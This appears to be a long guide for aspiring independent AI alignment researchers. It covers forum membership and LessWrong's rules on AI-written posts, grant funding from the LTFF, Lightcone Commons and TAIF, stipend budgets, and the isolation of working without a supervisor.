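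The AI Alignment Forum's administrators usually offer membership only after someone's work has excited several existing members, whose votes count towards a separate Alignment Forum karma score. In a reply on *How does one get invited to the alignment forum*, an administrator planned to read a person's comments and ask, "would I reliably promote content like this?" The administrator admitted that nobody had been paying active attention to promotions or new members for a while, and found it hard to explain what made a comment good enough.

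Applicants have found this frustrating. On *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, a doctoral student in interpretability recalls applying twice in 2020 and hearing nothing both times. A co-author who was already a member contacted a moderator, who suggested posting on LessWrong and having the work promoted from there. They posted from the co-author's account instead, so the student couldn't answer comments on their own post. The review queue opened the following year and should prevent that problem. A grant-maker can still infer very little from a newcomer's lack of Alignment Forum membership, since some established researchers aren't members either.

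### The rules on AI-written text

A newcomer who asks a language model to write a post will probably not get it published. Under an earlier policy, LessWrong let established users post AI-assisted writing if they spent at least a minute on every 50 words, checked every claim and avoided typical AI-assistant style. First-time writers could not use any AI text. The moderators later decided that the style rule had worked as a ban, and that they had enforced it fairly consistently on new users but very inconsistently on existing ones.

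In 2026 LessWrong replaced most of that policy. Authors must now put AI-written text in a labelled block that names the model. This applies to text a model wrote and a person edited, and to text a person wrote and a model substantially edited. It doesn't apply to light editing, code, or facts and arguments that the author found with a model's help and put into their own words. Software scores each post for signs of AI writing outside the blocks and automatically rejects those above a threshold, even when the author is well established. New users may use the blocks, but the moderators say a first post made up largely of them is unlikely to be accepted.

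One moderator's reasoning bears on whether a post is evidence about its author. People read a post partly to learn what its author believes and why. If a reader asks about a confident claim, and the author has to admit that a model wrote it and that they aren't that confident, the post has misled the reader about what the author thinks. Another moderator put more weight on the author's implied promise that each sentence is worth reading. A commenter called writing something yourself a "proof-of-work", a sign of effort that is much easier to produce with a language model.

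Neel Nanda objected that the rules seemed to cover several of his own popular posts, including the guide to interpretability discussed above. He dictates a draft, has a model clean it up in his style, then edits the result. He thought readers would take a labelled block as a sign of low quality and skip it. Habryka replied that tidying up dictation was fine, but that having a model rewrite several sentences in a row or add paragraphs was not. The detector had given Nanda's posts a score of zero. Nanda suggested letting authors declare that they stood by a text as if they had written it themselves. Habryka didn't trust people to judge this correctly, and said that even users with high karma often got it wrong.

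The moderators of the EA Forum (2026), the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, first asked authors to disclose their use of AI. Some disclosed trivial uses, while others posted low-effort AI text and claimed to have edited it substantially. Since July 2026 the moderators have been testing automatic labels based on a score from Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector. Someone trying to build a reputation on either site is safest using a model for research and criticism but writing the sentences themselves.

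### Steven Byrnes's path

Byrnes was a physicist at Draper, a nonprofit research and development laboratory near Boston, when he took up AI alignment as a hobby around March 2019. He had a full-time job, children and little knowledge of the field, and he hoped he might eventually write helpful comments on other people's posts. He started with a talk on the subject for beginners, because he found it easier to study when he had a use for what he learned. He gave the talk once, then tried and failed to give it to a second audience.

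Next he blogged about some original ideas, which turned out to be bad. He then blogged about different ones in his free time for about a year. Around June 2020 he began looking for funding to work full-time, and applied to the LTFF. The fund rejected him but gave him specific advice about what he was missing. He found the advice hard to follow alongside a job, and began working through it slowly.

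People passed Byrnes's rejected application around, and a few months later he had an offer from elsewhere. He announced that Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, and a donor lottery run by the Centre for Effective Altruism would pay for a year of full-time work. In a donor lottery, people pool their donations and one donor, drawn at random, decides where all the money goes. According to his CV, Byrnes began full-time safety research in March 2021, two years after taking it up as a hobby. He kept his job until the new income was certain, so he never had to live on savings.

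Byrnes is now a research fellow at Astera, a nonprofit research institute. He has more than 31,000 karma on LessWrong, where he was still posting in August 2026. In *My AGI safety research*, his review of 2025, he wrote that he was working on the same threat he had been "hobby-blogging" about in 2019. The threat is that someone will work out how the human brain learns and use that to build a more powerful kind of AI.

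Byrnes has written that he couldn't have got into the field without LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and he is probably right. But his posts didn't persuade the fund best placed to read them, at least the first time. He got his money because an application he had written for one funder reached another. He was also already a working physicist. For a newcomer with a job, the most useful part of his example may be that he had a year of public writing, a rejection with reasons and a firm offer before he gave up any income.

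### Objections to relying on posts

Most new posts get little attention from the people whose opinion would count most, so silence alone is weak evidence that an idea is bad. Wentworth says that experienced researchers ignore most posts that don't look very promising to them, because there are too many to read and arguing about one takes work. An independent researcher who commented on his guide warned that the forum can seem to welcome every idea, when many of its regulars mainly want to discuss certain problems in certain ways. He advised newcomers not to tie their self-worth to it. Wentworth suggests privately messaging a researcher to ask for feedback, since people are much more likely to say what they think when asked. It probably helps if the post is about that researcher's own work, as Ruth's was.

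A post's karma can reflect readers' agreement as well as its quality. Comments get separate votes for the two, and on the EA Forum, which copied the feature from LessWrong, agreement votes don't affect karma. LessWrong's guide describes no separate agreement vote for posts, so readers who like a post's conclusion can only show it by raising the post's score. High-karma users' votes also count for more, so the score leans towards the tastes of people who have already done well on the site. *Issue with AI alignment diversity of opinions as competetive*, by a writer who had trouble getting published and lost their account, calls this kind of filtering gatekeeping. One rejected author's complaint is hard to assess, but anyone who suspects a pattern can look through the rejected posts.

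Style can also mislead voters. During the 2026 debate over AI text, one participant reported seeing obviously AI-written posts reach about 20 karma. But grant-makers don't have to rely on the score. Habryka's model refers to material that shows understanding, and a fund manager can read a post whatever its karma. Karma probably matters more for whether anyone finds the post.

Some newcomers worry that publishing their best ideas would be dangerous. In 2023 a programmer who hoped to work on alignment wrote on the EA Forum that funders want to see good ideas, but a good idea about how AI systems work might also help someone build more powerful ones. A clever new algorithm would show skill but carry the same risk. Public notes on textbooks would be safe, but the programmer thought they mostly showed conscientiousness.

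The worry that an idea could be dangerous if published can justify keeping that idea private, but it is a poor reason to publish nothing. A newcomer can build a reputation on harmless work, such as replicating a paper or finding the flaw in a published argument, and then show the sensitive idea privately to a researcher who has read that work. If the researcher is impressed, they can give a reference without describing the idea. Beginners are also bad at telling which of their ideas are new, so an idea that seems dangerous to them may well be familiar inside the large AI companies. But they can't take a post back once others have copied it, so it makes sense to ask someone experienced before publishing.

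AI-written text could also make posts weaker evidence in general. In the invented example above, 5% of the applicants who couldn't do good research had written an impressive post. If language models raise that to 25%, the odds become (1/9) × (0.50/0.25) = 2/9, and the chance that the author of an impressive post is capable falls from 53% to 18%. Honest newcomers lose the most, because they have no other record.

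Detection of AI writing has held up better than some people expected. When LessWrong published its earlier policy in 2025, commenters predicted that such writing would become much harder to spot within months. In July 2026 the EA Forum's moderators described the detector Pangram as remarkably accurate, but they were comparing it with their own judgement, so they may have missed AI posts that fooled both. A critic of LessWrong's new rules cited a study in which another detector, GPTZero, gave long human-written essays an average 15% chance of being AI-generated. The critic added that people writing in a second language benefit a lot from a model's help, and that scrupulous authors will obey the rules while others ignore them. Someone who partly agreed replied that readers use good writing to find good thinking, and would lose that clue if everyone's prose improved but their thinking didn't.

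Even a perfect detector of AI prose would miss a post whose author reworded an argument taken entirely from a model, which the rules permit. Grant-makers who read posts will probably have to look more closely at evidence a model can't easily supply, such as a long public exchange with a critic or several years of posts. A call in which the applicant explains their own work would also help.

### Forum posts and peer review

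The independent researcher whose security paper got into a workshop in 2026 thinks newcomers should aim for peer review instead. Nanda's guide treats blog posts, preprints (papers put online without review), workshop papers and conference papers as reasonable ways to publish. The workshop author strongly disagrees about blog posts and preprints, because no expert has to examine them. The author calls peer review "basically free mentorship". Friends and strangers online can say that a project is cool, but reviewers have to read it and say what is wrong with it. A researcher without a supervisor has few other ways to get detailed technical criticism.

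On this view, even a rejection is useful because it shows what the field values and where the reasoning failed. It also corrects the author's sense of how good the work is. The workshop author had given an earlier economics paper a 65% chance of acceptance, but the journal rejected it. They then put the chance of rejection at 70% for the workshop paper, which was accepted. An accepted paper brings an invitation to a meeting of people who work on similar questions, where a newcomer might find a mentor. Workshops often also take short papers and posters, which are easier to get accepted.

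The AI Alignment Forum's founders thought journals and conferences might once have been the best way to organise a field, but that a well-designed forum could now do better. It could publish work immediately and collect ratings from many readers, which they described as a form of peer review. Byrnes has several times considered submitting to journals and decided against it. One commenter on Wentworth's guide argued, by contrast, that alignment needs to become an ordinary academic field, with concrete problems and ways to measure quality. The commenter worried that researchers might spend too long on conceptual agendas and achieve little.

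Posting on the forum is much faster than publishing at a workshop. The workshop author spent four months writing the paper after getting the results, whereas Ruth could post hers in a week and might hear from the original paper's author the next day. But a newcomer on LessWrong can't count on being read, while a workshop's reviewers have agreed to read the submission. Those reviewers may know little about alignment, however, and a short paper on a familiar kind of experiment will suit them better than a new way of thinking about agents.

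Whether to post on forums or submit a paper depends largely on the work. Someone with experimental results can post an early version, use the comments to fix it, and then submit a paper to a workshop that accepts work already posted online. A grant-maker then has something to read within weeks and an independent reviewer's judgment within months. Someone doing conceptual work like that of Wentworth and Byrnes has fewer suitable venues and will probably depend on the forums for longer.

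## How small grants are decided and what it means to live on them

Applicants to the LTFF submitted a one-sentence summary of their project, a longer description and a proposed budget. They could set a deadline for a decision and let the managers share the application with other funders. The fund ran three rounds a year in 2019 and 2020. Asya Bergal, who became its chair in February 2021, let people apply at any time. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023), she guessed that this had helped a good deal, because the LTFF was the only funder that would consider any kind of project at any time.

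The fund's managers mostly had other jobs and read applications for three to ten hours a week. In the spring of 2019 they used independent votes and discussion to agree on a list. By 2023 the chair assigned each application to one manager, usually the only person to study it, and then gave it a second look herself. Bergal thought the fund had turned from a "lively epistemic forum" into a "solitary grantmaking machine".

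After a manager approved a grant, the chair and the director of EA Funds reviewed the amount, and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity behind the fund, had to accept the grant before the money was paid. The Long-Term Future Fund's April 2019 report describes a case in which CEA refused. The managers had recommended $20,000 for Lauren Lee to work on preventing burnout, but CEA found that the request did not meet the legal requirements for grants to individuals. The managers recommended a revised version in the next round, and CEA turned that down as outside the fund's usual scope. A private donor who knew about the application funded it instead.

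### What persuaded the managers

References and personal acquaintance matter a lot in the published decisions, more than Habryka's three kinds of evidence might suggest. In the Long-Term Future Fund's August 2019 report, the fund manager Alex Zhu explains why he recommended $23,000 for Stag Lynn's year of technical study. Lynn had won a gold medal in the Latvian mathematics olympiad and had helped to run summer programmes for gifted teenagers. Zhu thought Lynn would do more good by studying on his own than by finishing his degree or taking a job. Lynn was also living with Zhu at the time and doing odd jobs for him. Zhu disclosed this, and Habryka gave a second opinion, but he knew Lynn too.

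In the same round, Zhu recommended $30,000 for Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel to spend about a year and a half on the mathematics of self-reference. Zhu had talked to him in some depth, and MIRI had offered him an internship. Another of Zhu's grants that August went to a friend from university, and one in the spring went to a man he had founded a company with.

A former manager who commented on Bergal's post thought this was a pattern. The managers had little time, so they relied on people they knew, and applicants they already knew were much more likely to get money. They could easily miss promising people from outside effective altruism. The commenter had left for other reasons, but this was part of why they did not come back.

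Habryka barely knew Orpheus Lummis, who asked for $10,000 to study machine learning before a doctorate, but still recommended the grant. He said he felt least sure about this recommendation that round, but it was also the smallest grant, so he was comfortable with less checking. For Alex Turner's $30,000 grant, which supported research towards a thesis on "Limited Agent Foundations", he relied on researchers who were more enthusiastic about the work than he was, and he doubted he would have recommended as much without them.

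The managers seldom made explicit estimates of what a grant was worth. In 2023 one of them guessed that they did so for between 5% and 20% of grants. Another had made estimates for whole classes of grant, such as those to independent researchers, and applied rough rules to individual applications. This manager had a sense of what a "breakeven" grant looked like, one only just worth making. For an application costing *X* times as much, the manager asked whether *X·C* breakeven grants would do more good than *C* grants like this one, with *C* chosen to make both numbers whole.

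Suppose the breakeven grant pays a beginner $20,000 and a stronger applicant asks for $30,000. Then *X* is 1.5, and with *C* = 2 the manager compares three of the beginners with two people like the applicant. The manager still has to make a judgement, but it takes the price into account, so the same person could be worth funding at $30,000 but not at $60,000.

### How much people were paid

By 2023 the managers had a common starting point for living costs, which was about 70% of what they estimated the applicant would earn for similar work in industry, in the place where the applicant planned to live. They usually granted requests close to that figure. They might adjust other requests, and were more willing to cut a high one than to raise a low one. Habryka, who used the same rule, wanted to pay enough that talented people would not all go into industry, but not so much that the grants attracted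 people looking for easy money with little supervision.

Habryka also thought self-employed people should get 20% to 40% more than employees, because they pay for their own insurance and bear taxes and administration that an employer would otherwise cover. Someone who could earn $100,000 in industry would get $70,000 under the basic rule, which by his estimate is worth about as much as a salary of $50,000 to $58,000. If a manager added his supplement, the grant would be $84,000 to $98,000.

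The rule produced very different grants for people doing similar things, as these examples show. The monthly figures are simple averages, and some grants may cover expenses as well as pay.

| Purpose | Decided | Amount | Period | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical study | August 2019 | $23,000 | 12 months | $1,900 |
| Research on self-reference | August 2019 | $30,000 | about 18 months | $1,700 |
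| Study and research, and starting a local group in Buenos Aires | April 2023 | $6,000 | 6 months | $1,000 |
| Study of mathematics and machine learning | April 2023 | $14,136 | 6 months | $2,400 |
| Interpretability research | February 2023 | $50,000 | 6 months | $8,300 |
| Moving into technical safety work | November 2022 | $65,000 | 6 months | $10,800 |
| Alex Turner's research, by then well established | April 2023 | $220,000 | 12 months | $18,300 |

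One reader asked why the fund compared its grantees' pay with industry rather than university salaries, since many were doing academic work. A manager replied that professors' compensation partly consists of prestige and job security, which the fund couldn't offer. This argument is reasonable for someone with a job offer from a technology company but weaker for a beginner whom no such company would hire, although the estimate of industry pay should also be lower for the beginner.

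When the Transformative AI Fund's team took over in 2026, it reported that the LTFF had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million. That averages about $43,000 each, but the average is a poor guide to a typical stipend. The total includes grants to organisations as well as individuals, and grants for a week's expenses as well as a year's living costs. In the sixteen months to April 2023, the amounts ranged from $800 for a university admissions fee to $401,537 for a research group. A few large grants can also raise the mean. In the spring 2019 round, the 21 grants averaged about $41,700, but the median was $30,000, and one organisation received $150,000.

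### Odds, delays and overwork

In 2020 the LTFF received 211 applications and funded 34 of them, or 16%. From March 2022 to March 2023 it received 878 and funded 263, or 30%. Bergal's figures cover every kind of applicant, so the odds for someone seeking living costs for a first project may be different. The fund had far more to spend in the later period, when it gave away about $9.1 million, compared with $1.3 million in 2020. The applicants may also have improved, so the higher rate doesn't show that the managers had become less demanding.

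Funding conditions also changed considerably during the second period. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, and effective altruist projects lost a large source of money. The LTFF raised its standard to a level that would have excluded 28% of its earlier grants from 2022. By July 2023 the fund had less than $1 million in reserve and had been spending about that much every month. Its managers put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of the applications they wanted to fund. One person who had applied in April wrote on the forum that they had emailed twice in four months without a reply, and a manager apologised.

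Long waits were unusual, but they had a large effect on the people who experienced them. Between January 2022 and April 2023, half of applicants had an answer within 29 days. The mean across the fund's history was 54 days, because a few applications took a very long time. Someone planning to resign from a job needed to allow for a long wait.

Bergal blamed the fund's structure and, to a fair degree, herself. EA Funds had one full-time employee. The managers had no formal boss and put their main jobs first, so she could not count on them to keep regular hours or meet deadlines. Fixed rounds had given everyone one busy stretch they could plan for, but open applications gave them many deadlines to track. Managers left often, and new ones needed more of her time, so she increasingly delayed decisions. Hiring people she considered weaker made this worse, because she didn't know how far to trust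 their summaries and felt obliged to reread the applications.

The former manager who worried about personal networks instead wanted full-time managers, even if they had less expertise, because they could investigate strangers properly. Bergal also favoured a full-time chair, but was confident that lower standards for managers would lead to worse grants. She was less sure whether faster answers might make up for that.

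### Why the LTFF closed

In August 2026 Caleb Parikh, who then led the fund, gave his reasons in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. He was speaking for himself, and his diagnosis differed from Bergal's. He agreed that small grants need dedicated staff, but he thought full-time grantmakers lose contact with research and with running organisations, and struggle to form convictions about unfashionable ideas. The LTFF had depended on people who did that kind of work most of the week. Those people now had other work that seemed more valuable, and other funders were making many of the grants the LTFF had once made nearly alone.

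Legal difficulties also wore Parikh down. Some of the grants he was most excited about, including ones to individuals, took disproportionate time and created disproportionate risk for CEA. A charity that pays another charity can rely on the recipient's legal status, but one that pays a person has to make sure the person's work is charitable. Parikh noticed that he was starting to choose which grants to consider based on what CEA could manage. He thought CEA's caution was reasonable, but he didn't want to keep working within it.

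Lee's case shows that the difficulty dated back to at least 2019. By 2023, lawyers were asking for extra passages in the fund's public reports to justify its stipends and eligibility rules. A manager warned readers that some of the wording was a compromise and might confuse them. Parikh wrote that CEA was improving its procedures.

The LTFF had roughly $3.7 million left. Parikh's post describes the division in two ways, but in both the LTFF managers decide where most of the money goes. In one passage, the whole balance moves to the new fund, with the managers still controlling up to three quarters and the rest available for the new fund's own grants. In the other, the managers spend three quarters, about $2.8 million, on existing applicants and longtermist projects, and give the new fund about $0.9 million.

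Much of their share was to pass through Lightcone Commons, a platform Habryka had just started, which waived its fees on the LTFF's money to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. A reader replied that personal ties were a bigger problem than fees, since in such a small field the people handing out the money would often be friends or former colleagues of the recipients.

### The Transformative AI Fund

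The Transformative AI Fund (TAIF) opened on 11 August 2026. It focuses on technical AI safety and AI governance, along with supporting fields such as forecasting, according to the EA Forum's *Transformative AI Fund* (2026). Lowe Lundin runs it full-time and was hiring a second person to work mainly on grants. EA Funds has therefore chosen full-time staffing, which Parikh had doubts about. He advises the new team, but did not want the fund to use the LTFF's name because he thought the old fund's reputation belonged to particular people.

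Individuals can apply to TAIF at any time without an introduction. Lundin expects most grants to be under $150,000 and few to exceed $300,000. He declined to promise a response time at the start and warned that the first months would be slow. He promised quarterly reports with figures on the fund's performance, the first before the end of 2026.

TAIF may be less useful than the LTFF to someone who wants to study for six months. Its opening $0.9 million would pay for about 21 grants at the LTFF's average of $43,000, so a lot depends on how much it can raise. Lundin also thinks the field has plenty of ways to develop people, including courses, fellowships and grants for study, but too few ways to start organisations. He hasn't excluded study grants, but an applicant with an early-stage project of their own probably fits his plans better. Giving What We Can's donor page, *Effective Altruism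 Funds*, lists TAIF as a programme it supports but has not yet evaluated.

### Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Commons lets funders decide where their own money goes, either by choosing projects or by following evaluators they trust, instead of having a single committee. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) explains how their choices are combined.

Each evaluator ranks projects by priority. An evaluator might want the first dollars to go to project Alpha until more money there would do no more good than at project Beta, and then want both funded until a third project looks as good. Funders can rank projects the same way, and can also rank evaluators. If two funders want to support the same thing, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away.

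Suppose one funder is giving away $3 million and another $1 million, and both want to fund an independent researcher. The larger funder thinks the researcher should get $20,000 in total, and the smaller thinks $30,000. They split the first $20,000 three to one, so the larger funder pays $15,000 and the smaller $5,000. The smaller funder then pays the last $10,000 alone, and nobody can veto the grant. An unusual project therefore has a chance if it convinces one evaluator whose advice a funder follows.

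An evaluator first has to notice the application. Staff give each application initial ratings and run it through Pangram, the AI-text detector also used on the EA Forum, so that no evaluator has to read every application. Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed this in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026). He had helped evaluate more than 200 applications in a recent round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which uses the same basic method, and thought the process was breaking down under the load. He planned to skip anything outside his main interests.

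Any evaluators who read an unknown applicant's application may know its subject well, but perhaps none will read it. Evaluators receive 2% of the money that follows their recommendations, which is $400 on a $20,000 grant and $20,000 on a $1 million grant. Most presumably care about more than the fee, but the fee gives them little reason to spend a day on a small request.

The application is short. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding*, applicants describe what they are working on, what they would do with money, who is involved, and some practical details, and they can edit their answers after submitting them. If an individual's work counts as charitable, the platform provides fiscal sponsorship, which means an existing charity receives the money and takes responsibility for its use. Some funders can also pay for work that doesn't qualify. Habryka's organisation has a company,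 separate from its charity, that can sign contracts with people doing such work, so one legal obstacle to grants from the LTFF needn't prevent a grant through Lightcone Commons.

People in India and Russia will probably still be unable to get one of these grants. An applicant from India suggested that the company buy his research as a service, since Indian law treats that differently from a foreign donation. Habryka thought this might work and promised to look into it.

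He expected the first round to distribute between $15 million and $25 million, including about $2 million from the LTFF and $10 million from the investor Jaan Tallinn if others matched it. Applications closed on 23 August 2026, with recommendations due around 23 October and payment within another month. Lightcone Commons' *An end-to-end platform for ambitious philanthropy* shows that the platform had decided the grants and published its results by mid-November.

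A commenter objected that people could wait two to five months for a decision. Habryka expected the average wait to be closer to two months after the first round, and hoped to move to monthly rounds in 2027. Meanwhile, funders can give trusted people a budget for immediate "direct grants". If someone advances $10,000 to a project this way and the project wins funding in the next round, the first $10,000 of that funding goes back into the person's budget. Habryka wants most of the successful applicants to eventually get some money this way within two weeks.

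### Other sources of money

Several former LTFF managers also planned to keep working part-time through the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which was putting about $2 million into Lightcone's first round. People whose work concerns how society reasons and finds things out can use Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*. Ought, an AI research nonprofit that the LTFF once supported, sponsors this fund. The fund accepts individuals and also enters each application in the general round, so applicants get a second chance without applying again.

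Other offers suit particular projects better than general living costs. The Cosmos Institute's *AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners* describes grants of $1,000 to $10,000 for people who then have 90 days to build a prototype. The institute chose the winners from hundreds of applications. The Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* (2026) offers money, computing and office space in San Francisco or Berlin, with a deadline of 31 October 2026. Foresight favours people who will take part in person, so the offer is less useful to someone working from home in Leeds, but it could help a researcher who is tired of working alone.

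More funders don't necessarily mean more independent decisions. Lightcone imported live applications from the LTFF, Manifund and grantmaking.ai, and some of the same people evaluate for more than one funder. Donors can also wait to see whether someone else will pay first, which *Launching Lightspeed Grants* (2023) called "donor-chicken". The post argued that weeks or months of uncertainty are especially hard on small experiments, because the wait can take longer than the work.

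### A year of income from grants

Daniel, a hypothetical programmer in Chicago, earns $100,000 a year and quits his job to do alignment research. A fund offers him 70% of his salary for six months, or $35,000. He applies for a second grant of the same size at the start of his sixth month, when he has a result to show. The decision takes two months and the payment another month, so he has no income in months seven and eight. The second grant supports him for the rest of the year.

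Suppose income tax and self-employment contributions take a quarter of his grant income, and he pays $500 a month for health insurance. The figures below cover only the ten months of the year for which he has funding.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Ten months at $5,833 | $58,333 |
| Tax and contributions | −$14,583 |
| Health insurance | −$6,000 |
| Equipment, software and an accountant | −$1,750 |
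| Left for rent, food and everything else | $36,000 |

He has $3,000 a month to live on. In his old job, at the same tax rate and with insurance paid by his employer, he would have had $75,000 for the year. He accepted 30% less pay, but his spendable income has fallen by more than half. He also has no pension contributions, paid holiday or sick pay. Without the two-month wait he would have had $44,750, so the wait cost him $8,750.

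He could avoid the gap by applying for a renewal at the end of month three, but that is halfway through the first grant, and he might not have found anything yet. He could ask for a longer first grant, though a manager who doesn't know him may prefer to risk less. He could also ask at the start for two or three months of extra money to cover the wait for the next decision.

On the same assumptions, with no gap, the $90,000 that Wentworth expected in 2021 would leave $59,750 to live on, or nearly $5,000 a month. He was well established by then, so his figure is a poor guide to a newcomer's first offer. Turner's grants also grew. Habryka kept recommending him, and the LTFF's payments rose from $30,000 at a time to $220,000 for a year of work in 2023.

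### Living on savings

Daniel could have paid for the same year himself with $43,750 in savings, since he would owe no tax on it. He would have needed nobody's approval and could have changed topic whenever he liked. But he would have used up money that might have gone towards a house or a pension, and no informed stranger would have indicated that his plan made sense. A fund's rejection is weak evidence against a project, for the reasons above, but it is sometimes useful to have before quitting a job.

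Many people combine savings and grants. Daniel has $15,000 saved and spends about $3,650 a month, so his savings alone would last about four months. The first grant adds $26,250 after tax, which extends that to a little over eleven. He can save around $4,400 during the six funded months, but the gap between grants costs him about $7,300, so even in a year when both applications succeed he needs nearly $3,000 of earlier savings. If the second fund rejects him, he finds out at the end of month seven, with about $15,700 left to cover another four months. That is probably long enough to find a programming job, unless he waits until the money is nearly gone to start looking.

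Habryka recommended a $30,000 grant for Tegan McCaslin in 2019 partly because he wanted her to have a comfortable financial runway while she worked alone and tried out at organisations. He had seen people leave a job that didn't work out and almost immediately enter what he called "emergency mode", in which they had to put short-term income ahead of learning and research.

Savings also protect against a shock that hits all the funders at once, as FTX's collapse did in 2022. Austin Chen, who shared a $200,000 LTFF grant with two others that year to build a forecasting website, asked in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026) how much of the field's funding would survive a crash in the value of the leading AI companies. He suspected that Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, another large donor, had much of their wealth tied to AI. The two had tentatively offered about $15 million of the roughly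 $24 million listed for Lightcone's first round. One commenter thought a crash within two years was not that unlikely. In a crash, an independent researcher could lose a grant just as every other fund ran short of money and technology companies stopped hiring.

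## Working alone: isolation, feedback and mentorship

Savings or a grant can pay for an independent researcher's time, but they don't come with a supervisor or colleagues. In a laboratory or a doctoral programme, a supervisor helps to choose the problem, points out mistakes early, says when it is all right to stop, and expects a draft by a set date. Colleagues offer company and a lot of informal correction. Hobbhahn adds that mentors make sure people learn to plan and criticise their own research, which nobody does by default for someone working alone.

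People with no help in choosing a problem can spend months comparing options. *Stop Applying And Get To Work*, from late 2025, urges newcomers to start useful work without waiting for a programme to admit them. One commenter on it had spent a long time working out which disasters to prevent, and how, before noticing that "not specializing was slowly killing me". Later in a project, a mistake from the second week may not surface until the twentieth, and a researcher who suspects the whole idea is bad has nobody to agree that it's time to drop it. Private deadlines are easy to miss because nobody else knows about them. Isolation makes these problems worse, since a colleague would probably have noticed them.

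### The default path of a solo project

Hobbhahn thinks that people working alone typically scale down their project at every obstacle until the grant runs out. Ruth, the invented programmer from Leeds, avoids this because she has regular calls with another researcher. Without those calls, her six months might go as follows.

1. She proposes to find out why a published method for detecting deception fails on long prompts in four language models, and to repair it. The fund manager knows alignment in general but has never used the method. The plan sounds plausible, so he approves it.
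2. In the first month she reproduces the failure on a small model, and the project seems to be on schedule.
3. In the second month she discovers that the larger models need more memory than she can afford to rent. She expects to get round this soon and keeps trying.
4. By the end of the third month she has dropped the larger models.
5. In the fourth month she finds that the failure has several causes. Even the reduced project is too ambitious, so she picks one cause and gives up on the repair.
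6. She makes progress on that cause, but the grant is about to end, and she spends the last weeks writing up what she has.
7. Readers praise the effort and the early findings. Ruth is disappointed with the project and moves on to something else.

Ruth works hard, and each cut is sensible by itself. But she always compares the smaller project with the larger one she can no longer do, never with the best new project she could start that week. A supervisor who had worked with large models could have warned her about the memory before she applied, and might have told her in the third month to drop the project. Hobbhahn points out that supervisors often urge people to cut their losses, whereas independent researchers have to make that decision alone.

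His description is a guess based on his own experience and many conversations, and he doesn't estimate how many projects go this way. He suggests that this happens because nearly everything that would improve a solo project requires the researcher to act first, for example by writing to a stranger or showing someone an unfinished idea. Newcomers may find this frightening, or may not realise that they are allowed to do it.

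### Richard Möhn's four years

Richard Möhn, a programmer in Kagoshima in southern Japan, spent four years trying to become an alignment researcher and described the attempt in *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020). He finished a bachelor's degree in computer science in 2014. In April 2016 he became a research student at Kagoshima University, where he studied what happens when people interrupt a system that learns from rewards. He also spent much of that year looking for a job or internship at an alignment organisation. Then he supported himself with part-time work and wrote code that he hoped would persuade BERI, and later Ought, to hire him, but neither did.

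Paul Christiano funded Möhn for nine months between January 2019 and January 2020. Möhn had decided he needed $5,000 a month. He built a program for answering hard questions by splitting them into smaller ones, and later listed 23 possible research projects and chose one. He also studied the basics of machine learning for the third time. When the money ran out, he applied to the Long-Term Future Fund and one other fund. Both rejected him, and he left the field in March 2020.

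According to Möhn, he needed better results, or people who could vouch for him, to get more funding, but he needed funding to have time to pursue either. He lived in Kagoshima, far from any centre of alignment research, so he didn't meet researchers in daily life, and family reasons made him unwilling to move. He missed the best conferences and summer schools, and felt he couldn't afford the others.

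He tried to reduce his isolation by keeping a public calendar of alignment events, so that he wouldn't miss them again, and by organising an online writing group. In early 2020 he got a place at AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small teams work on a research project, and the organisers chose his proposal for one of the teams. He then failed to raise the money to support himself while the camp ran, from March to May. He missed being able to tell whether something worked, as he could in programming. Research left him "full of doubt whether what I'm doing is useful", and he thought more feedback would have helped.

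Möhn blames no one else and names some faults of his own. He dawdled, and got this under control only when his funding was ending. Each job application took him up to a week, and he later thought the applications had badly disrupted his research.

His opinion of what he should have done kept changing after he left. Two weeks after publishing his account, he thought his biggest mistake had been chasing results and jobs from the start instead of spending 2016 to 2018 learning machine learning. By December 2020 he thought doing projects might have been fine if he had stayed in one area, perhaps the theory of programming languages, which already interested him. In May 2021 he added that staying in one area would also have let him keep building relationships with its researchers. A good supervisor might have suggested one of these options in 2017, although it isn't obvious which.

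### Procrastination and doubt

In 2023 another researcher used an LTFF grant to try independent work for two months, spending a week or two on an open problem in each of several subfields. They loved the freedom and found it easier than expected to start contributing. But they struggled with procrastination and never knew whether they were heading in the right direction or had done enough for the day. They suggested that independent researchers may feel guilty about taking a holiday when donors are paying. Coding and running experiments took less time than they had expected, while deciding what to do next and writing up the results, where a supervisor would have been most useful, took much longer.

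This researcher worked at home for the first month and at a desk in a local effective altruism office for the second. The office helped a lot, because other people got them to take breaks and could give quick feedback on their work. The researcher also had a month's more experience by then, which may explain some of the improvement. They wanted to continue, but a second funder turned them down. While they waited for other decisions, they signed up to deliver food to pay the rent.

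The former MIRI researcher mentioned in the discussion of self-study had a harder time. When their contract ended in 2023, they wanted to know whether MIRI was right that nobody else's research had a chance of making AI safe. They saw that this question might take forever, so they decided to stop and re-evaluate at the end of September. By then they still had no answer, and they carried on without setting a new date. Over the next two months they began to avoid people because they were embarrassed by how little they had done, and they came to dread sitting down at their desk.

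The researcher eventually gave up on the question and applied for anything that would teach them practical skills. In January 2024 they went to London for ARENA, an engineering course held in an office shared by several AI safety groups, where they found it easy to work ten hours a day. Explaining half-formed ideas to the other participants helped turn them into a research project. The researcher credits both the people around them and the relief of no longer having to settle the big question, so working in the same office three months earlier might have helped them less.

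### Whether mentors or money are scarcer

Within months of being stuck, this researcher was supervising four people who had applied through SPAR, a mentored research programme. The researcher soon became the bottleneck, because the four needed decisions about experiments and the researcher put off thinking about them. The researcher particularly avoided questions whose answers might mean discarding much of the work, so the team sometimes continued for far too long on wrong assumptions. It was also harder to change direction because the researcher had promised a three-month plan and a final write-up that included everyone. A second round with new people went better.

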